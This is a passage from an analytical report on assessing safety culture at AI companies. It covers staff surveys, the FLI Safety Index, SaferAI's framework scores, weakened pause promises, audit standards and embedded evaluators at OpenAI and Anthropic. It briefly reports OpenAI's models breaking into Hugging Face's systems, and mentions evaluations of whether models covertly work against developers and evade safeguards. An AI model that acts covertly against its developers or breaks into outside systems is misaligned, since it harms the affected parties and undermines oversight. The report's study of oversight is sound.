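The tester's departure also raised the team's score by 0.3, though the manager had not improved. This bias can be large if most of the people who leave are critics. In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 at OpenAI who had worked on the safety of highly advanced AI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. He described the departures as people "individually giving up" and thought that most of those who left shared his doubts about the company.

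Let $d$ be the share of a team that leaves, $x_L$ the average score that the leavers gave, and $x_S$ and $x_S'$ the average scores of those who stay, before and after. If nobody new joins, the team's average changes by

$$(x_S' - x_S) + d\,(x_S - x_L)$$

Only the first term reflects a change in anyone's opinion. Suppose, for illustration, that the 14 leavers would have rated OpenAI's commitment to safety at 2 out of 5 and the 16 others at 4, both before and after the departures. The average would rise from 3.1 to 4.0 although nobody had changed their mind. In a survey of 1,500 staff, the same departures would move the average by about 0.02, too little for anyone reading the company-wide score to notice that nearly half of a safety team had left.

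An episode at OpenAI shows how a count of open dissenters can shrink because dissenters leave. After the board removed Altman in November 2023, 95% of staff signed a letter demanding his return. At least four people known for their concerns about safety apparently did not sign, including Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, who co-led a team on controlling future AI systems. All four had left by the following May, one of them because OpenAI fired him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. If the letter had circulated again that summer, a larger share of staff would have signed even if no remaining employee had become more loyal.

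Departures don't prove that a culture is bad, because people also leave for money, family or a better project. Their arrival at another company can mislead an assessor too. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic. If people who leave a company over safety are harder to please than most, their new employer's score may fall even though it has just hired people who care a great deal about safety.

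An assessor could follow the same people from one survey to the next to tell whether results changed because people changed their minds or because staff joined and left. Respondents can label their forms with a code that only they can reconstruct, for example one made from the last letters of their parents' first names, so that the assessor can match answers without knowing who gave them. In a small team, a determined manager might still guess some of the codes, so the forms should stay outside the company.

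Someone outside the company should run a separate survey of people who leave and publish the results beside the staff score. The survey should ask what they tried to change and what happened, first as they leave and again a year later, when most will have less to lose by answering.

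## Judging a company from outside

Staff surveys and exit interviews depend on people who are willing to answer. An investor, journalist or regulator who can't question anyone at a company has to rely on what it does in public. People readily infer a company's disposition from such evidence, but it usually has an innocent explanation too.

| What an outsider sees | What people take it to show | An innocent explanation |
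|---|---|---|
| A vague safety policy, or none | Safety has low priority | The company has strict internal rules that its lawyers don't want to publish |
| Few safety staff, or little spending on safety | Leaders aren't worried about their models | Engineers on the product teams do the safety work |
| A broken commitment | Safety gives way when it becomes expensive | The company learned that the commitment was a mistake |
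| Safety staff leaving | Leaders ignore them | A rival offered them more money |
| Silence after an incident | The company cares more about its reputation than about learning | It doesn't yet know what happened |

Favourable signs are just as ambiguous. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. That may show that the company was willing to put safety before the product, but users had been mocking the update, so the company probably gave up little by withdrawing it.

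Safety staffing numbers would be useful, but companies seldom publish them. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked nine developers how many technical staff worked mainly on safety. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on the immediate safety of its products. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects without saying how many people worked on them. Even a full set of numbers would depend on who counts as safety staff, since a company could raise its figure just by reclassifying the people who build its content filters.

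Commitments are better evidence, because outsiders can sometimes check whether a company kept them. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although it had committed to share those results. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept their voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. But companies have good reasons to keep their security measures secret, so some of the low scores for security may reflect secrecy rather than broken commitments.

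### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, uses evidence of this kind to grade companies. The Summer 2026 edition of its index, the fourth, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

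The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026. In April they also sent the companies a questionnaire of about 35 questions on whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and safety teams. Seven experts on AI and its governance, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

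| Company | Overall grade and score | Governance grade | Quality of whistleblowing policy (out of 10) | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | 5.7 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | 5.4 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C− | 5.6 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 4.7 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | 0.0 | Yes, except on whistleblowing |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | 0.5 | No |
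| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 1.0 | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | 0.0 | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | 0.5 | No |

The governance grade comes closest to a judgement of safety culture. One of its four indicators covers legal structure, including whether anyone has the power to put safety before profit. At Anthropic, for example, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can appoint a growing share of the board.

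The other three indicators are about whistleblowing. "Whistleblowing Policy Transparency" covers how much of the policy outsiders can read. "Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis" gives 29 features of the policy, such as anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, a score from 0 to 10, with a 0 wherever the institute found no information. "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record" covers whether staff can raise safety concerns without fear and expect someone to act on them, which is close to what a climate survey measures.

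### What the reviewers saw

The institute gave its reviewers grading sheets with evidence on each company. The sheets' best practice for reporting culture includes an anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. No company's entry cites such a survey, so the reviewers had to judge the climate inside nine companies mainly from news reports and the companies' public statements.

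Anthropic's entry contains three pieces of evidence. In July 2024 the company gave up clauses that stopped departing staff from criticising it. The institute knew of no public case of whistleblowing or retaliation there since its summer 2025 edition. Anthropic had also endorsed a Californian law that protects whistleblowers at AI companies.

Google DeepMind's entry is longer and less flattering. An AI engineer says Google dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel, but Google disputes this. The other recent cases concern a sales employee and a former Google Cloud director, who both say they suffered for reporting a manager's personal misconduct. A tribunal dismissed the sales employee's claims.

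Only the engineer's case has much to do with AI, and none of the three shows what happens when a tester at Google DeepMind reports a dangerous result. Google also employs far more people than Anthropic, so it would likely have more public complaints even if both treated people equally well. If one employee in 10,000 brought a public complaint each year, a company with 200,000 staff would have about twenty complaints a year and one with 5,000 would have about one every two years. The reviewers may have allowed for this, but readers can't tell whether they did.

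An empty record is even harder to grade. The institute found no reported cases for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers said there was little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation either. All three companies received an F for governance. In the sheets, few public leaks also count as a good sign, on the assumption that the company deals with problems internally. But few leaks, like few reported problems, can also mean that staff are afraid to speak up.

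### How far to trust the grades

Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain, so two reviewers who agree on every indicator can still end up more than a full grade apart. Suppose both give a company an A (4.0) for its legal structure and a D (1.0) for its treatment of whistleblowers. The reviewer who gives legal structure 70% of the weight arrives at 3.1, a B, while the one who gives it 30% arrives at 1.9, a C−.

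Readers can't tell how often this happened, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes no measure of agreement between reviewers. An average of C may therefore hide sharp disagreement. Confidentiality makes it harder for companies to pressure a reviewer, but the institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming anyone.

Small changes in the grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, missing a C+ by 0.02. (One passage of the report still gives it a C+.) If five reviewers graded a domain, a B instead of a C from one of them would have kept OpenAI at a C+. Between the two editions, the panel also gained a member and the index gained two indicators.

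The reviewers may share a bias too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the approach penalises developers who publish their models' weights and let customers add their own safety controls.

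One way to test for this bias is to leave out existential safety, the domain in which the panel's views on catastrophe should matter most. The published scores show that Anthropic would still come first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and that Mistral would still come last. Only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud might change places. The panel's worries about catastrophe therefore seem to lower the grades without changing the ranking much. This check wouldn't detect a bias in how the institute chose the other indicators, which is closer to Mistral's complaint.

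The index also rewards disclosure. Google has no public whistleblowing policy, but it scored slightly higher on policy quality than OpenAI, which publishes its policy, because Google had described its own to the institute. A company that kept an excellent policy secret would score 0, the same as a company with no policy. One of the 37 indicators gives credit simply for answering the questionnaire, and another gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Whether a company endorses the call is some evidence of its attitudes, but a company could refuse and still test its models carefully.

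Candour can also count against a company. OpenAI disclosed that staff across the company were using the model before outside testers had finished their work, and the institute's report lists this among the industry's weaknesses. Four of the companies ignored the questionnaire, so the reviewers had no such answer from them to criticise.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges many of these limits. It says that companies control what they disclose, that it can't verify their claims and has to assume official reports are truthful, and that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements. It also says that looking at documented practices may undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture. The evidence stops before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, so OpenAI's C for governance doesn't reflect how the company behaved afterwards.

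### Scoring the documents alone

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, uses much narrower evidence, only the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published. The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, gave the criteria fixed weights, and published their reasoning for all 780 scores. A reader who disagrees with a score can look up the passage behind it, which isn't possible with a reviewer's grade in the index.

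The scores were low. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. The median was 18%, and a framework that matched the best company on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The study and the index give nearly opposite impressions of how easily staff can speak up at xAI and OpenAI. SaferAI's researchers gave xAI 75% for "speak-up culture" and OpenAI 25%. The index gave OpenAI 5.4 out of 10 for the quality of its whistleblowing policies and xAI 1.0. Both pairs of scores may fairly describe what the assessors read. xAI promises to protect whistleblowers in its framework, while OpenAI forbids retaliation in a separate policy that SaferAI's researchers didn't score. But neither pair shows whether staff at either company dare to speak up.

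A good framework is some evidence of a good culture, even though a company can write one whatever its engineers do, because specific commitments are risky to break. Californian law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a large developer's own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Leaders who expected to ignore their framework would therefore have a reason to keep it vague. This argument is weaker for companies whose models are far from any danger threshold. On 16 of the study's 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that the researchers count as leading in capability. The researchers suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

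Comparing two versions of a framework may reveal more than scoring one. When Google DeepMind updated its framework, it replaced the names of three councils that oversee safety with the phrase "appropriate governance function". It also changed its wording on revising safety arguments after further testing from "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary". xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the cyberattack thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. They may have been badly chosen, but a company that removes a threshold just after its model exceeds it should explain why. The study found no clear justification for xAI's changes.

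### Promises to pause

Some developers used to promise to stop developing or releasing a model if they couldn't make it safe enough. According to the index's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such promises. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. Google DeepMind's framework lets it defend a release on the grounds that the model adds little to the risk competitors' models already pose.

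Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which people show by what they choose when they have to give something up. The same distinction applies to dispositions. A company that promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do is stating a very strong commitment to safety. The reviewers see the retreat from that promise as revealing a weaker commitment, and one of them wrote that Anthropic's change had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, Russell said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

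The companies mainly argue that a promise to pause unilaterally may not make anyone safer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if competitors continue with weaker safeguards. Even before its February change, Anthropic said in its framework that it might lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because the extra risk attributable to Anthropic "would be small". Anthropic also published long explanations of the change, which the SaferAI researchers contrast with the unexplained changes at Google DeepMind and xAI.

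This argument is reasonable for a single decision, but it becomes dangerous when every company uses it. If each new model is only 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market, every company can truthfully say that it added little risk, yet the tenth such model is about 2.6 times as risky as the riskiest model before the sequence began.

The change at Anthropic has at least two explanations. The company may never have been willing to pause alone, or it may have been willing until it concluded that pausing alone would only help less careful rivals. Timing would help to distinguish them. A company that changes its policy well before any model nears the threshold has probably rethought it, while one that does so a week before a launch has probably found it inconvenient. The retraction itself is weak evidence, because a company that knows it won't pause alone is more honest if it says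 so. If B never promised to pause, it has nothing to retract and may look steadier than A, though it may be less willing to stop.

By June 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. A company would say this whether it sincerely feared its rivals or wanted credit for a promise it would never have to keep. The index criticizes the proposals for not specifying what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide. Each company could answer those questions without waiting for its rivals, and whether it does would be better evidence of its intentions than another endorsement.

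### When marks become targets

Grades also change the behaviour they measure. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical relationships that had seemed dependable stopped holding once governments tried to use them for control.

Published whistleblowing policies could also become weaker evidence once companies are graded on them. Suppose that, before grading, 60% of companies whose staff trusted the reporting channels published their policy, and 20% of the others did. Finding a published policy would have tripled the odds that staff trusted the channels. Now suppose that publishing a policy earns marks, and the shares rise to 95% and 90%. Finding one would then raise the odds by only about 6%, even if the policies were as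 well written as before. A missing policy would still halve the odds, but few companies would lack one.

This hasn't happened yet, since only Anthropic and OpenAI among the nine have published a full policy. But the incentive exists. The institute's website lists ways for companies to raise their future scores "with relatively modest effort", and its advice to Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek includes establishing and publicising a whistleblower policy. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the index was already affecting companies' internal discussions. More than half had answered the questionnaire, which he took as a sign that they care, though they may care about their grades rather than about safety. The SaferAI researchers also warn that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly to improve their reputation.

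The institute's indicator on track record is a partial defence. Its reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, even though they found the company's whistleblowing policy reasonable. But a company can improve its public record by settling disputes quietly as well as by treating people better.

If companies were marked on results, it would be harder for them to score well just by producing a document. The institute's 29 features of a good whistleblowing policy include regular figures on what happened to reports, how long investigations took and whether the people who reported were satisfied. All nine companies scored 0 on this. Large companies such as Microsoft and Siemens already publish annual whistleblowing statistics, so such figures are feasible. But they would become targets too. If an AI company lost marks for having many reports,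 managers would discourage them, and if it gained marks, staff would file reports about trivial matters. Someone from outside would have to read the reports to find out whether either had happened.

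## Auditing culture: standards, access and independence

An outside auditor who could read a company's internal safety reports would still need a standard to judge them by, such as a rule that someone must answer every report within a month. The auditor has to say whether the company keeps its promises or meets a rule, and needs evidence that others could check, whereas a questionnaire only has to produce a score.

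### Claims that could turn out false

Suppose a developer promises that at least 90% of the staff who work on its models know where to report a safety concern. If an auditor asks 100 of them, chosen at random, and only 80 answer correctly, the true share is probably between 71% and 87%, which would break the promise. An auditor can't test the statement "We care about safety" in this way, because nobody has specified what caring would require. A company could make that statement whether it had delayed three launches or none.

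A developer could replace part of a safety slogan with claims that an auditor can test. For example, it might promise not to release any model until it has resolved every test result that its safety framework classes as dangerous. The auditor could then compare the dates of test results with release dates. Such claims could all be true of a company whose leaders privately find safety tedious, but that company would at least be behaving well in ways that matter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar approach to technical questions, in which outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims.

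Financial auditors also distinguish between a control that looks sound on paper and one that worked all year. To check a reporting hotline, an auditor could read the policy, then have colleagues submit ten test reports at odd hours and record how long each reply took. The hotline may pass and still receive no real reports because staff don't trust it. The auditor can survey staff about their trust in it, but she can mainly certify that the survey was sound. Outsiders can judge that, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6.

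### Measure 8.3

The closest thing to a public standard for culture at AI companies is one measure in the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drew up in 2025. Companies that sign the Code promise to "promote a healthy risk culture". They also promise to take appropriate steps so that the people responsible for managing systemic risks (roughly, large-scale risks from the most capable models) approach them in a reasoned and balanced way. The measure gives seven example indicators of such a culture, including anonymous staff surveys.

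| Indicator in Measure 8.3 | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework to staff | Whether staff can describe the rules for stopping a release |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk | Minutes of release meetings, for objections and the replies to them |
| Incentives and independence encourage unbiased risk assessments and discourage excessive risk-taking | Bonus rules, and who decides evaluators' promotions |
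| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | The questions, the response rate and the raw counts |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on reports | A random sample of past reports, and what followed each one |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | The dated messages and the policy |
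| The company doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks | Dismissals, demotions and poor reviews after such disclosures |

This list would need substantial additions to serve as an audit standard. The survey indicator has no threshold, so a company where 55% of staff are comfortable raising concerns could claim to meet it. The seven items are also only examples, joined by "and/or", and a company could offer other evidence instead. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether the same company had kept its promise because one had looked at the survey and the other at bonuses.

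The indicator on retaliation concerns people who give information to "competent authorities", and a non-profit evaluator working inside the company isn't obviously one of those. A tester who told a government office that a model was dangerous would clearly be covered. If she told an outside assessor instead, her protection would depend on whether a court or another law treated that disclosure the same way.

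The Code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with their obligations under the EU's AI Act, although following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the promise about culture. The European Commission can fine companies for breaching the Act, but poor staff survey results wouldn't in themselves be a breach.

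Other parts of the Code may prove more useful to an auditor than the measure on culture. At least once a year, signatories must assess whether they have followed their own framework, and report any instances of non-adherence and the reasons for them in that assessment. They must also keep track of key decisions about systemic risk and give that information to the EU's AI Office on request. An official who read five years of reasons for broken rules would learn something about a company's culture. If every reason was a launch date, for example, that would be strong evidence, even without a survey, that the company puts launch dates ahead of its framework.

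A rule in Californian law is much easier to audit. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to provide an internal channel through which staff can report catastrophic risks anonymously, and to send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. An auditor can use a list of dates to check whether a company complies, but not whether the updates were useful.

### Promises of outside audits

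In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI describes it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, as an agreement to "independent assessments of our safety controls", and neither description mentions culture.

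An assessment of controls can examine practices that culture affects without assessing the culture itself. Suppose a company requires two senior people to approve every release. An auditor of controls would check that the form has both signatures, but would have no particular reason to ask whether either person has ever refused to sign, or what happened to the last person who did.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. If auditors there or elsewhere check a company only against its own safety framework, they will assess its culture only where the framework makes commitments about it. They would check for an annual anonymous survey only if the company had promised one, and a company that made no commitments about culture could not fail that part of the audit. It would therefore help if regulators set a few minimum requirements that apply regardless of what a company's framework says.

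### How much an audit can assure

Even with a good standard, one audit can deserve much more confidence than another. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ in how much non-public information auditors see, how far they rely on the company's word, and how much of the company they examine. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. AAL-2, which gives auditors more access and a broader view of the company, is their near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors would be able to rule out significant deception by the company.

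Brundage and colleagues include staff interviews in the access auditors should have, in proportion to the audit's scope and level of assurance. The levels suggest different uses for an interview. For example, a company might say that its evaluators can ask for a launch delay. At AAL-1, the auditor relies mostly on what the company gives her, so an interview would help her understand its documents. An engineer could tell her which form evaluators fill in and who receives it. At AAL-2, she could ask five evaluators about the last request and compare their accounts with the emails.

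At AAL-3 she would presumably want to find people the company hadn't mentioned, such as contractors and former staff. At AAL-4 she would also have to consider that managers might have coached everyone. One candid employee could expose the coaching, but if all fifteen interviewees told the same reassuring story, she still couldn't rule it out, since good coaching would produce the same result. Culture may be the part of a company for which AAL-4 is hardest to reach, because a manager who tells someone in a corridor to drop a concern may leave no trace, while a hidden model leaves traces in computing records.

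Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to state their assumptions and to lapse when those no longer hold. They would monitor fast-changing software continuously and assess slower-moving things, including safety culture, in periodic deep reviews. Periodic review seems right for a company's underlying cultural assumptions, but staff can change their minds in an afternoon about whether it is safe to speak. A September finding that OpenAI's safety researchers felt free to talk to outsiders would have needed checking again in October, after the company dismissed three of them. An auditor could list in advance the events that would require a new check, such as a new chief executive, a dismissal that staff connect with safety, or the loss of a fifth of a safety team.

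### Auditors on the payroll

Somebody who works at the company could notice those events as they happened. In 2023 Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argued that frontier developers need internal audit. In most large companies, internal auditors are employees who check whether risk management works, and they report to the board rather than to the executives whose work they examine. Schuett suggested that such auditors at an AI company could identify ineffective practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

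The Code similarly requires signatories to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for providing assurance to the board or another independent body about how the company manages systemic risks. An internal audit function or its equivalent supports that person, with external assurance "as appropriate". Small companies can instead have the board's supervisory members periodically review how the company manages these risks.

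Internal auditors could use nearly every source of evidence that outsiders struggle to get, without the company having to reveal trade secrets to outsiders. They could read test logs and drafts of risk reports, sit in on release meetings, and compare what departing staff say with what the company later changed. They could check personnel records to see whether people who raised concerns were promoted more slowly than their colleagues.

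Internal auditors are less independent because they have salaries, and perhaps shares, to lose. Reporting to the board protects them from executives but not from a board that doesn't want to hear about problems. A frightened tester may also see no difference between the internal auditor and the legal department. So it would make sense for the internal team to collect the records and for an outsider to conduct the interviews. The outsider could also repeat a sample of the internal team's checks, as financial auditors do before they rely on a client's own auditors.

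### Psychologists in the boardroom

Financial regulators have been examining culture at the firms they supervise for over a decade. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), concluded that it had focused too much on banks' balance sheets and too little on how their leaders made decisions. From about 2011 it hired organisational psychologists to work alongside its ordinary supervisors. Dutch law already required financial institutions to run their businesses soundly and with integrity, so DNB could begin without a new law on culture.

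A DNB team typically starts with a subject, such as how a bank's board takes risky decisions, and reads the minutes and papers on it. It may send out a questionnaire. It then interviews board members and people who report to them, and watches a board meeting, noting who speaks, who interrupts and what happens when somebody disagrees. The team looks for a pattern that explains what it has seen, and presents that pattern to the board for discussion.

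In a 2015 book on this work, DNB described problems that balance sheets don't show, including leaders so dominant that nobody contradicted them and boards whose members avoided conflict by not challenging each other's proposals. A board can act on findings this specific. For example, if the minutes of ten meetings record no objection to the chief executive's proposals, the other members can at least explain why.

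The method has no set threshold for dominance, so two psychologists may judge the same chief executive differently. Board members who know that a supervisor is watching may disagree with each other more than usual. It is also hard to show that the work prevents failures, because nobody can observe how the same bank would have fared without it. Not every regulator wanted to follow DNB's example. In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority dropped a planned review of culture across the banks, preferring to work with firms individually, and politicians accused it of becoming too lenient.

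DNB's work is closer to expert judgement than to an audit against a standard, but it has advantages that no assessor of an AI company has. A bank can't turn the supervisor away or choose a friendlier one. Banks pay for supervision through a compulsory levy, so they can't threaten to withhold the fee. And if a board ignores what the psychologists found, DNB can order changes.

Legal powers don't guarantee that auditors will think independently. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its examiners had missed so much before the financial crisis. Many of these examiners worked inside the banks they supervised. Beim interviewed about two dozen of the Fed's staff and found that they deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up to their own bosses. One said he had watched examiners adopt a bank's point of view within three weeks. So someone should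 probably audit the auditors' culture too.

### OpenAI's four assessors

AI companies have recently borrowed the idea of examiners who work on the premises. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access partly because how a company handles a model can matter as much as what the model is like, for instance when the model behaves worryingly and staff have to respond.

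On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help find and correct unwanted behaviour | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will also publish some findings |
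| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within the agreed run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |

All four are assessing models, tests or safeguards. As Mowshowitz points out, none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI and Transluce intend to spend about eight weeks in early 2027 on a further assessment, which would come closest to a study of culture because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions. If Transluce sees enough of those decisions, it could find out whether bad results ever change them.

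The limits on talking to staff would matter more to an auditor of culture than to someone testing a model. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none has access to Slack, where staff write to one another.

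Slack messages would be valuable evidence because staff write most of them without an assessor in mind. An auditor could search the two days after a dangerous test result and see whether the replies were about the danger or the schedule. The auditor would also see a lot of gossip and private distress. Companies could limit this exposure by having an AI system read the messages and report only counts or summaries. Brundage and colleagues mention AI-generated summaries as one way to handle material too sensitive to share directly.

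Using AI agents to study tone and motive would be risky for now. When outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Those agents were examining what other agents had done, and interpreting sarcasm between engineers is unlikely to be easier.

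Under Apollo's publication terms, OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

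That rule makes sense for facts about training data, because an engineer may misremember and the facts can be checked against records. But it would ruin a study of whether staff keep quiet about safety concerns. If eight testers told Apollo in confidence that they were afraid to report a dangerous result, there might be no independent record of their fear, and Apollo would have to ask OpenAI, their employer, to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, the public might learn only that it had declined to attest to something.

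OpenAI says there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and they have a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. That access may matter more than open conversation for the technical questions the four are studying. Mowshowitz is glad of the assessments and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but doesn't think the assessments fulfil Altman's promise.

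The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed agree that its November terms for outside auditors don't match the access it promised in September. Tomek Korbak wrote that "employee-like access" had turned out to be an overpromise that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Mikita Balesni recalled that during his last week, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why anyone was still negotiating after Altman had promised so much, and nobody had a good answer. All three researchers have reason to think badly of OpenAI, but readers can compare the September promise with the November terms for themselves.

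### Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced a month earlier, is broader. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these in public without revealing what was removed.

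The most important access term for auditing culture may be an informal one. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. An engineer who thinks her manager ignored a result can presumably mention it to METR informally. At OpenAI, if she isn't on the approved list, Apollo would have to involve the company before discussing the substance of her concern with her.

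METR's role also covers more of the company's conduct. Amodei said that embedded evaluators should verify that a company adheres to its safety practices and commitments, which is the job that Mowshowitz found missing at OpenAI. This fits METR's existing plans, since its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes assessing the risk of losing control of AI for each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. But a team can check whether Anthropic followed a procedure without learning why people followed it. METR is best known for measuring what models can do, and interpreting how people behave in a tense meeting takes other skills, which is why DNB hired psychologists.

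Anthropic is building three tiers of access for embedded evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in that tier for now, though Anthropic says it will consider expanding its rights. Readers of a report from an "embedded evaluator" at Anthropic therefore need to know which tier the evaluator is in.

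The terms could easily have been more restrictive. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes negotiations in early October in which, according to two people familiar with them, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. One idea under discussion was to have lab employees observe the embedded teams as they worked, to protect trade secrets. An observer who sat in on interviews would also discourage employees from disclosing problems unrelated to trade secrets.

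Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, isn't independent, and Anthropic can take back any authority it has. On independence, he quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

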